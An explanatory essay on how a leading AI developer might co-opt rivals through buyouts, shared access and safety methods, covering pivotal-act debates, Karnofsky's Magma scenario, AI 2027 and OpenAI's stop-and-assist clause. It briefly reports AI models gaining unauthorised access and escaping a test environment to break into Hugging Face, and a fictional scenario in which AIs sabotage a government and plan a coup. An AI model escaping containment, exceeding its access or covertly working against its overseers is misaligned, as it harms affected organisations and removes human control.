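# Co-opting rival AI developers through buyouts, partnerships and shared access

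## What it means to win over a rival AI developer

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many researchers worry that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. Alignment is the work of preventing this. An aligned AI reliably does what its principals intend. Its principals are the people who decide what to use it for, such as a company's leaders or a government.

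Suppose one developer, the leader, builds the most capable AI system in the world and aligns it. This does not make its rivals' systems safe, because rivals build theirs with their own staff, data and computers. A later developer is any developer that reaches dangerous capability after the leader. Some may be companies that nobody has founded yet.

The leader's principals could try to stop rival developers by force, or they could try to co-opt them, which means getting each rival to agree to an arrangement that stops it from being a danger. They could buy a rival, merge with it, let it use the aligned system, or teach it the methods that made the system safe. How much protection co-option gives depends heavily on the developers that refuse and on those that emerge later.

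Ability already spreads between developers more easily than safety does. A developer can gain some of a stronger model's ability by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that the stronger model's safeguards do not reliably transfer with it. If the developer then releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, users can cheaply train away its refusals. Ability also spreads quickly. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, has testified that American models' lead over foreign ones has shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six.

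### The chance that someone fails

If each of n later developers has probability p of failing to align its system, and their outcomes are independent, then all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one fails. If the leader wins over eight of them and those eight stop building, the chance that at least one of the remaining two fails is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still almost one in five.

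Nobody has measured p, and 10% is only an illustration. The calculation also overstates the benefit of co-option, because it treats the two developers who stayed out as no more reckless than the eight who joined. A holdout is a developer that refuses the leader's offer or cannot accept it, perhaps because its government forbids the deal. Some holdouts will refuse because they think the danger is exaggerated. If each of the two fails with probability 30%, the remaining risk is 51%. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a related warning from the AI company Anthropic that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

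Good intentions do not remove the problem either. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group of agents who all want the common good, any one of whom can launch an initiative alone. If each follows its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than is best, because the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. A developer judging whether its own system is safe enough to switch on is in much the same position.

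The formula also simplifies by assuming that developers fail independently. If they all rely on the same flawed technique, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, it is p. Competition may raise the chance of failure by leaving less time for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race.

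All of this matters only if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that if the first group builds a safe AGI and the world lets other projects keep running, one of them will likely build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. A reader replying to the essay doubted this, arguing that the leader's AI could deter attackers and help people withstand attacks, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses. The reader also thought the leader's head start might keep growing. The reader later conceded that attack is often easier than defence, and that a careful leader might lose its head start to less careful projects.

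The calculation can account for this objection by lowering p. If the world's defences stop a failed system half the time, the effective p falls from 10% to 5%. The risk is then about 40% with ten developers and about 10% with two. Good defences greatly reduce the risk, but it still rises with the number of developers.

### Force and its critics

A pivotal act is one decisive use of an aligned AI that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the first group able to carry out such an act must do so, and the usual examples involve force. Critch says "forcibly" could mean hacking rivals and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get them shut down, or threatening to do any of these things unless they stop.

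Andrew Critch accepts the danger from later developers but rejects the plan for a company to attack its competitors. He argues that a company with this intention will struggle to hire and other institutions will not trust it. Rivals who learn of the intention will fear for their own safety and race harder. He proposes instead that the company show its alarming new capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate everyone. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that reaching the same result through many institutions is safer than through one laboratory acting alone, but admits that the coordination may never happen.

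Another reader pointed out that the real disagreement is over whether anyone could persuade the United Nations in time. People who favour pivotal acts mostly know that it would be a better authority than a private company, but they don't expect anyone to succeed. Co-option is attractive partly because it avoids this disagreement, since the leader needs only its rivals to agree, not a world body.

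### Ownership, access and methods

If the leader buys a rival, merges with it or takes a stake large enough to control its decisions, the leader's principals can end the dangerous project or run it under their own rules. This reduces n in the formula by one, unless the rival's staff leave and start again elsewhere.

In *Coopting Disruption*, the law professors Lemley and Wansley (2024) describe how Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft co-opt startups that might displace them. The companies fund these startups, ration their access to data and networks, lobby for rules that small firms struggle to meet, and buy the ones that become a threat. Lemley and Wansley classify the purchases by what the buyer does afterwards with the startup's people and technology. The most extreme kind is the "killer acquisition", in which the buyer shuts the technology down. They cite an estimate that 5 to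 7% of drug companies' purchases of biotech startups are of this kind. More often the result is less clear-cut, and the startup's people end up improving the buyer's existing products.

Lemley and Wansley consider all this harmful because it deprives the public of whatever the startup would have invented. But shutting down a dangerous AI project is a benefit, and it is what the leader's principals are paying for.

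If the leader lets a rival use the aligned AI for its products and research, the rival can stay in business without training a dangerous model of its own. But it can still train a competing model while using the leader's system, and distilling that system would give it a shortcut. Access therefore reduces n only if it replaces the rival's own project, which an access agreement does not guarantee.

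Sharing safety methods changes how safely a rival builds AI. These methods are techniques for aligning a system, testing whether it is aligned, or limiting the harm if it is not. A rival that adopts them keeps its company and its project, so the number of developers, n, stays the same, while each developer's chance of a failure, p, falls. If all ten developers adopt methods that halve p to 5%, the chance of at least one failure is 40%, much worse than the 19% that comes from winning over eight of them outright. If the methods cut p to 1%, the chance is just under 10%, which is better than winning over the eight. A developer that would never sell itself can also still use a published technique.

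### Why principals may prefer an offer

The leader's principals will probably make offers before they consider an attack. No one could have tested this prediction, because no one has yet had an aligned AI powerful enough to stop every rival.

One reason to expect business leaders to try to win over a rival AI developer is that they are used to buying competitors. Lemley and Wansley reproduce emails from 2012 in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wondered how much to pay for young companies such as Instagram that could become "very disruptive to us". On the day Facebook bought Instagram, he wrote to a colleague, "The thing about startups though is you can often acquire them." A leader with that experience who learns that a rival is dangerous will likely consider buying it first.

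An offer also demands much less of the people who carry it out. A purchase requires lawyers, while sabotage requires employees willing to commit crimes against people at other companies, possibly in other countries, and a mistake during sabotage could kill someone or start a war. The leader can also reverse most offers by withdrawing access or letting a partnership lapse, though a merger is harder to undo and nobody can take back a published method.

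Companies' behavior so far fits the prediction. Critch observed in 2022 that the successful laboratories did not seem to endorse pivotal acts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and sought a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate one. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Both men were looking for agreement and permission. This is limited evidence, because neither had the means to do otherwise, and people's scruples can weaken once new options appear. The prediction is also less certain for governments, which already have police, sanctions and armies.

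At best, these offers are legal or nearly so. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause in AI development looks very much like one of these. Safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company can legally pause alone, but Felstead thinks this achieves little.

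Lemley and Wansley, quoting the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, note that paying a competitor to close a plant is illegal outright, while buying the competitor and then closing the plant may escape liability. Courts also find it hard to tell whether buying a small startup harms competition. The leading AI developer could therefore face more legal trouble for paying a rival to stop its work than for buying the rival and stopping the work itself.

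Sharing safety methods falls somewhere in between. Some of it is presumably already lawful, according to Just Security, but company lawyers are nervous enough that members of the Frontier Model Forum have not discussed working together to counter distillation. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect such exchanges, and would also protect coordinated delays if the companies notify the Justice Department first.

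Lawyers disagree about how much of this protection companies need. Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But a suit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses the four companies of unlawfully coordinating a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether current law was adequate. Even an agreement that might survive in court could expose a company to years of litigation, with triple damages and class actions at stake, and Felstead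 expects that prospect alone to deter many companies.

### Three tests for any offer

One can judge how much danger an offer removed by asking whether the rival accepted, whether its dangerous work stopped or became safer, and whether anyone else took its place.

Acceptance is usually on the public record, and it is often partial. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of the Frontier Model Forum, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not, and neither is any startup.

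A rival AI developer can sell a stake, accept shared access or sit on a joint committee while its largest training run continues as before, so a signed deal is little evidence that its work has changed. How it uses its researchers and computers after the deal matters more, but outsiders often cannot see that.

The easiest test to forget is whether a new rival will replace the one won over, because the offer itself can cause this. In the 1990s Cisco dominated the market for computer networking equipment. It could not try every new idea itself, so it let venture capitalists fund startups with competing designs and then bought the winner at a premium. Lemley and Wansley recount that this premium justified the investors' bets. A leader known to pay well for dangerous AI projects would give investors the same reason to fund the next one.

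## Karnofsky's scenario: a leading company that offers deals first

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered what a careful AI company should do if it were about to build the most powerful AI in the world. He called this a nearcast because it assumes that the decisive events happen soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. His fictional company, Magma, expects to develop transformative AI, roughly AI that can do everything people do to advance science and technology, within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system.

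Magma's partner is IAIA, an imaginary international agency whose name echoes the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. IAIA tracks AI projects and tries to correct or close the dangerous ones. Karnofsky leaves open whether it is a private nonprofit or a treaty-backed body. Its influence comes mostly from its reputation. It has attracted excellent staff, and governments usually follow its recommendations.

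Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and IAIA are good actors, in both their intentions and their actions, and that each sees the other this way. He admits that this is rosy. The assumption makes co-option easier than it would be in reality, where a leader would have to spend much of its time convincing others that it deserved their trust.

The scenario has three phases, though Karnofsky expects the boundaries to blur. In phase 1, nobody has an AI that is transformative and reliably aligned. Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying too early, or wait while someone less careful deploys first. Phase 2 starts when Magma has powerful systems it can trust but incautious developers are still building their own. Phase 3 starts when misaligned AI is no longer much of a threat anywhere, and the main worry becomes what people do with AI that obeys them. Magma begins making offers in phase 1, before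 it has an aligned AI to share, and continues through phase 2.

### What Magma offers its rivals

Karnofsky's deals range from mergers and acquisitions to limited collaboration and agreements to share information. He imagines two companies that would both love to move slowly, but each hurries because it fears the other will develop advanced AI first and be less careful. A merger ends that fear because one management sets the pace for both. It also gives the combined company more people to work on alignment and a better chance of staying ahead. But it doesn't slow down a third company, which may hurry more once it faces a larger competitor.

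Magma could also let other developers hold equity in it, so that they profit if Magma wins. An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of beating Magma if it works carefully and a 30% chance if it races. Racing adds a probability c of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. If winning is worth 1 and the rival owns a share e of Magma, the rival can expect:

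- 0.2 + 0.8e from working carefully
- (1 − c)(0.3 + 0.7e) from racing

Without a stake, the rival does better by racing even when c is 20%, since 0.24 is more than 0.2. A stake of about 17% is enough to reverse that. If c is only 5%, the rival would need 63% of Magma before careful work became the better choice, which is close to buying the company. If c is zero, no stake below 100% is enough.

The relevant value of c is the rival leaders' own estimate. Equity can win over a developer that already takes the danger seriously, but it does little to persuade one that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

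Karnofsky expects deals to become easier once Magma is clearly likely to lead. When he wrote, he had the impression that companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter most in the long run, and a company that expects to win will demand generous terms to give up. Magma therefore needs to show its lead in order to bargain, but Karnofsky also warns that news of impressive capabilities can spur incautious developers to race harder.

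Karnofsky's answer is selective sharing. Magma publishes information that mainly helps others avoid harm, such as evidence that AI systems deceive their supervisors, or methods that prevent it. It shows demonstrations of AI capabilities only to developers it considers cautious, meaning those likely to make major efforts against misalignment. It guards its models' trained parameters from everyone, because a thief could run a stolen model with little further work. But knowledge of how to align a powerful AI often overlaps with knowledge of how to build one. Karnofsky thinks Magma should sometimes share such dual-use findings with cautious competitors, case by case, but he doesn't say how Magma would identify them when any developer that wants the findings has a reason to appear cautious.

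Some of his suggestions would help companies check whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain. Companies could let each other's AI systems inspect their projects and report only signs of danger. They could also buy chips with features that let other parties monitor their use or even shut them down. IAIA could broker such deals and endorse the companies that behave well, and suppliers of computing power might then favour those companies. These measures give holdouts a reason to join, but a developer with its own chips and money can still decline.

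### Keeping safe systems ahead

Karnofsky doesn't expect deals to reach everyone. In phase 2, Magma therefore tries to make the world harder for a misaligned AI to attack, mostly by selling or giving away its aligned systems. These systems find and patch security holes before a hostile system can use them, and they watch for signs of dangerous AI activity. They also compete for ordinary business, which leaves less money for developers of unsafe systems and for any misaligned AI trying to earn its own. Magma or IAIA could reward restraint by restricting some products to countries that accept inspection.

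The hope is that this advantage will grow over time. Customers and governments prefer systems they believe to be safe, so Magma's systems spread widely and attract resources. Magma then uses these systems to research more advanced ones and align those too. Meanwhile, IAIA can raise the standard for all developers, for example by requiring any sufficiently capable system to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used Magma's best techniques.

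Karnofsky gives several reasons why the plan could fail. Techniques that align today's system may stop working on its successor. Reckless developers may invest more and pull ahead. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times as many resources. In that case, having a majority of cautious developers would not be enough, and somebody would have to prevent almost every dangerous deployment.

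Karnofsky reserves "drastic measures" for the case where Magma or IAIA concludes, in either of the first two phases, that nothing milder will work. IAIA can then recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development by whatever means are necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. Magma can also argue for this and supply technology to help. As a last resort, they might advocate deploying an AI that could be catastrophically misaligned, if the alternative is letting others deploy worse ones. Karnofsky worries about how to make such a request to governments, because a government that hears how powerful AI is may decide to deploy its own as fast as possible.

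Even in a scenario with a well-meaning leader, a respected monitor and a comfortable head start, Karnofsky relies on defence rather than consent to deal with the last holdouts, and on states if defence fails. Magma never attacks a competitor on its own authority, which separates his plan from the pivotal acts that Andrew Critch criticised.

### Letting a rival go first

Two researchers published a reply that takes cooperation further. In their version, Magma helps other trusted developers align their systems, and the leading laboratories sign an agreement to deploy whichever AI is the most aligned, no matter who built it. They cite a related idea in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project and start assisting it.

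The researchers argue that whether an AI turns out aligned depends on luck as well as effort. For example, it depends on which research agenda a company happened to trust, so the developer that spends most on safety won't always end up with the safest system. Suppose Magma has a 10% chance of building an AI so well aligned that people could hand it control of the future, and a rival has a 4% chance. Magma finishes its alignment work and tests the result. The researchers think that in more than half of cases the tests will lower Magma's estimate for its own AI below 4%, and Magma will then prefer to let the rival try.

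This result requires a fairly good test. With a perfect one, Magma learns in 90% of cases that its system is misaligned, and defers each time. A test that passes 80% of aligned systems and fails 60% of misaligned ones would fail Magma's system with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 56%. A system that fails still has a 0.02/0.56, or about 3.6%, chance of being aligned. This is just under the rival's 4%, so Magma defers whenever its system fails, which is a little more than half the time. If the test passes only 70% of aligned systems, the chance that a failed system is aligned rises to 5.3%, above the rival's 4%, and Magma never defers.

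Standing aside also raises the chance that the deployed AI is aligned only from 10% to 13.6%, assuming a perfect test and independent chances of success. In the 90% of cases where Magma fails, the rival still succeeds only 4% of the time. Standing aside for a rival with a 96% chance of failure makes sense only if somebody is going to deploy regardless. The agreement would do far more good if the rival also tested its system and neither company deployed one that failed.

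The researchers' own toy model uses less extreme numbers. In it, one company puts a third more resources into alignment than the other, and the value of the future rises with the square of how aligned the deployed AI is. After testing its system, the more careful company still has about a 30% chance of judging the other company's system to be the better choice.

The researchers acknowledge that such an agreement would be hard to reach, partly because executives want the prestige of deploying first. They guess, very roughly, that helping other developers and writing the agreements would take between one and 36 months in the most favourable scenarios. The attempt might fail if it prompted incautious developers to speed up. The researchers also suggest that the intermediate lead Karnofsky assumes may be unlikely. They think laboratories might cooperate if the lead were more than two years, but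 would compete and spy on each other if it were less than six months. Stopping the misaligned AIs of developers outside the agreement is a separate step in their plan.

### Sharing control as well as profit

A company will find it easier to stand aside if it keeps some say over the winning system. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that exclusive control creates part of the pressure to race. If only the developer can steer a powerful AI, everyone who cares how the world first uses it has a reason to build their own. They propose AI systems that several parties can direct together, for instance by taking in the beliefs and values of more than one user. Companies and governments could then oversee one system instead of racing to build several.

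Shares in Magma would give a rival money, but no influence over what Magma does with its AI. That influence could matter a great deal to a rival whose leaders fear Magma's intentions, and even more to a government. Critch and Krueger also see a safety benefit in shared control, because a committee is less likely than a single party to accept a risk to everyone that serves only one member's agenda. They suggest that each member could have the authority to start a shutdown.

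They also describe how two rival teams might combine when each believes its own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted mediator helps them work out who would probably win a race, and they merge their efforts, giving the likely winner slightly more influence. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem gives some support to the hope that they could agree, by showing that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's current estimates, cannot go on disagreeing. But rival AI laboratories hardly start from the same assumptions, and a team that secretly expects to win has little reason to reveal why. For disagreements that discussion cannot settle, Critch and Krueger suggest looking for plans that every party can accept given its own beliefs.

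Critch and Krueger acknowledge that companies that share control may fail together, fall into groupthink, or gain too much power over the public. Shared control also has to stay attractive after the deal. A member who thinks the committee is ignoring it can leave and start a competing project, and by then it may have learned a lot about the system.

### Yudkowsky's deadline and Christiano's reply

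In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated online how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, with many social difficulties already resolved, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years, and they could decide not to scale their systems up enough to destroy the world. After that, he said, too many people would have AGI code that could destroy the world if somebody turned up its intelligence. Somebody would have to use an AGI to prevent this before the period ended.

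Yudkowsky's period resembles Magma's lead, but Magma's lead ends when a second developer catches up, while his period may include several developers from the start and ends when many more arrive. He therefore grants that the early developers restrain themselves, which is most of what co-option could realistically achieve among them, but argues that this only gives more time. Suppose the first three developers keep a perfect agreement, and their shared methods cut each newcomer's chance of failure to 2%. If fifty newcomers arrive and their chances of failure are independent, the chance that at least one fails is still 64%.

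Yudkowsky's example of an act on the necessary scale was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this. It stood in for a different act that he thought would be easier to align an AI to do but just as politically unacceptable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, suggested having the AI make progress on the alignment problem faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

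Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, disagrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period without a single decisive act. It can speed up alignment research and demonstrate the risk convincingly enough to change what companies and governments do. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities, such as insecure computers or profitable work that nobody is doing yet, that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Elsewhere he added that aligned AI could help to design, negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories.

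He also thinks a pivotal act would provoke the resistance it is supposed to avoid. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could impose a new world order, and governments would rightly see that as a threat to their existence. He concedes that persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards, and that the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence in them. He still gives it much higher odds than Yudkowsky gives survival overall.

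One reader of Christiano's list asked whether demonstrating what AI can do would motivate everyone else to build it, which is also Karnofsky's worry. Another doubted that aligned systems would use up the free energy, since their owners would hold them back. People may not trust an aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons or to release defensive machines across national borders, but a misaligned AI would not be limited by these concerns.

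### Where they part ways

Part of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. Christiano expects gradual progress, with slightly weaker systems transforming research or causing more ordinary disasters before any system can overpower humanity with exotic technology. Rivals would have time to see the danger, and defenders would have systems nearly as good as the attacker's. One reader traced Yudkowsky's view to the opposite expectation, that a single AI could suddenly gain enormous power over the rest of the world. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a company also called Magma, considers a timetable in which AI systems take only a few years to invent technology otherwise expected in 2050. This technology could give the systems, or the people who control them, overwhelming military force.

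Christiano argues that even then, calendar time is the wrong measure. If aligned AIs do much of the world's thinking, a few years could contain as much deliberation about new dangers as centuries do now. This is a fair point about research, but it applies less to deals. Shareholders have to approve mergers, regulators have to review them, and legislatures have to ratify treaties, and people will still do these things at roughly human speed.

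The pace of AI development isn't fixed either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three racing laboratories that get through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much effort each puts into research. If that is even roughly right, an early agreement to slow down could create much of the time that later agreements need. But the starting position looks worse than Karnofsky assumed, because the American lead that Chris Meserole described, four to six months, is at or below the bottom of the range for Magma's lead.

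Christiano and Yudkowsky also differ on how many developers can be left outside the deals. Christiano wants people with aligned AI to hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. On that view, each rival that accepts an offer weakens the dangerous side and strengthens the safe one, and a few holdouts may be tolerable. Yudkowsky's argument requires that nobody runs a world-destroying system, so winning over eight developers out of ten would only delay the catastrophe.

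Which of them is right depends heavily on whether defence can keep up with attack. One of Yudkowsky's defenders told Christiano that matching the strongest unaligned AI wouldn't be enough if attackers have the advantage. Christiano answered that protective technology would cover some dangers, and that states would restrict access to other dangers through laws and treaties. Where narrow restrictions proved impossible, he expected stronger general agreements, and perhaps eventually a world government. So he too expects that someone will eventually have to restrain those who refuse, but he expects states to do it, much later and with far better AI to help them. Nobody has evidence from AI systems this powerful that could settle the question. Until someone does, it would be reckless for a leader to assume that a partial set of deals is enough.

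### AI 2027: consolidation by order

One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, reaches the kind of consolidation Karnofsky hoped for, but by other means. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds that its most advanced AI is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes to slow down and build a safer system. Other American companies do not slow down, so OpenBrain risks losing its lead.

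The President then invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry for national defence. He uses it to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In the formula for the chance that someone fails, n falls by five at once.

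Almost none of this is co-option. The arrangement involves payment, but the five companies cannot refuse it, so there are no domestic holdouts. A government order would also largely avoid the antitrust problems that a private deal between competitors can raise. OpenBrain has no aligned AI to offer its rivals at this point, and state power is what stops them. Karnofsky has Magma try deals first and reserves compulsion for emergencies, whereas here compulsion comes first and allows the safety work to follow.

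The order has no force in China, where a rival company continues with its own misaligned AI. In July 2028 the two countries sign a treaty to halt their military build-up and deploy AI peacefully, with controls on AI chips so that each can check on the other. Neither buys a share in the other's project. Around 2030 protests break out in China, and the government's own AI sabotages its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, which the AI systems of both countries have been planning for years, then removes China's leaders.

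A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to distrust the next American offer. Yet the United States could offer alignment methods without giving up its own security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent AI. American leaders would therefore be better off if China's AI obeyed China's government than if it obeyed nobody, and they could share these methods purely out of self-interest. The obstacle is that a method that makes an AI easier to control may also make it more useful, including to an army. Magma faces the same problem when it decides what to publish.

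## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and its 2023 merger contact with Anthropic

The researchers who wanted Magma to let a better-aligned rival go first pointed to OpenAI's charter, which dates from April 2018. In it, OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival is close to reaching AGI first, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it.

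Under this stop-and-assist clause, the leader doesn't have to offer OpenAI anything, because OpenAI has already volunteered to help. The promise fits OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under the charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve this. OpenAI could therefore come second and still fulfill its mission, although its investors would lose a lot of money.

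The promise covers only one developer. In the earlier example of ten later developers, one withdrawal lowers the chance of at least one failure from 65% to 61%. The benefit would be larger if OpenAI's staff and computers helped the leader stay ahead of the other nine, or if its withdrawal persuaded some of them to slow down.

### What would set the clause off

The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It doesn't define success. The obvious reading is building AGI, which the charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but success could also mean building AGI that is safe. A rival with a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 50% chance of aligning it if it does, would meet the trigger under the first reading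 but have only a 30% chance of success under the second. The second reading would excuse OpenAI from helping when the rival most needs help with safety.

The charter also doesn't say who estimates the chance. A project with a constant 30% chance of success each year has a 51% chance within two years, while one with a 25% chance each year has only 44%. Forecasts of AGI differ by much more than this, so OpenAI's leaders could sincerely put almost any serious rival above or below 50%. They also can't see most of a rival's unpublished work, and the rival may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or to persuade OpenAI to stop competing.

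A close race makes the decision harder. Suppose a rival's chance of success rises steadily to 50% over two years. If OpenAI is on the same path five months behind, it has about a 40% chance over the same two years, and it would have to give that up because the rival's chance is somewhat better. If both companies believe they are ahead, neither will step aside.

The trigger also applies to each project separately, so it may not be met in the kind of crowded race that originally worried OpenAI. If five rivals each have an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, yet none of them meets the condition.

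The charter doesn't specify who decides whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so in practice OpenAI would. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could find reasons to reject it. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, notes that Anthropic's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It describes OpenAI's own incident in July 2026 as arguably worse. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each company therefore has some reason to doubt the other's caution.

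Assistance could mean anything from advice to a full merger. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, called the idea "merge and assist" in his notes and wanted OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. At the other extreme, OpenAI might say it was already assisting Anthropic when the two companies tested each other's models for safety. "Stop competing" is just as vague and could mean ending the largest training runs or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale.

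Antitrust law gives the companies a reason to leave the terms vague. The more precisely they specify which company will stop what work, the more evidence they give a plaintiff who alleges that the deal is an agreement to limit output.

The vague wording can reasonably be defended, because nobody in 2018 could have predicted what an AGI project would look like, and a precise trigger would probably be obsolete by now. But flexible wording helps only if the people in charge want to keep the promise.

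### A cheap promise becomes expensive

OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory in April 2018, with no outside shareholders and little to sell, so it had almost nothing to lose by promising to stop competing. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI's new "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors could earn.

According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, which drew on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, the clause was his top safety demand during the Microsoft deal. As the deal closed, he reportedly discovered that it gave Microsoft a veto over any merger under the clause. This is a second-hand report of notes by one participant, who now runs a competitor. If it is right, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block the strongest form of assistance little more than a year after promising it. The veto would not have prevented OpenAI from pausing alone or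 lending researchers to a rival.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

A separate provision that depended on AGI has also ended, while the stop-and-assist clause remains. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse if anyone achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who tracked the provision's wording over time, observed that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

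### What the 2025 agreements require

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The proposal didn't mention the charter. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version, in which the nonprofit controls a new for-profit company.

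The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that one of the state's conditions was that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) instead requires the company to publish the charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use.

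The California document is a signed agreement that ends only if both sides consent in writing, and the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes about it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats the result as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions". But the statement also says that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

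The clause still binds OpenAI, but weakly. OpenAI cannot take down the charter without breaking its agreement with California. Whether it can edit the charter is less clear, because the agreement identifies the charter by its web address and doesn't specify whether the text there may change. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but charter edits aren't on the list. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not include charter edits.

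An attorney general who sued OpenAI for ignoring the clause would have to show that a rival had met a condition that the charter describes only as "typical". The court would then have to decide what assistance OpenAI owed, which the charter leaves to future agreements. A rival probably couldn't sue, because the California agreement applies only to the parties who signed it.

The nonprofit has more practical power. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. The committee could therefore carry out part of the promise to stop competing, but the agreements don't mention any power to make the company help a competitor. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which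 decisions count as safety and security issues. The clause appears in the charter under the heading "Long-term safety", which is a good argument for treating a decision to invoke it as a safety issue.

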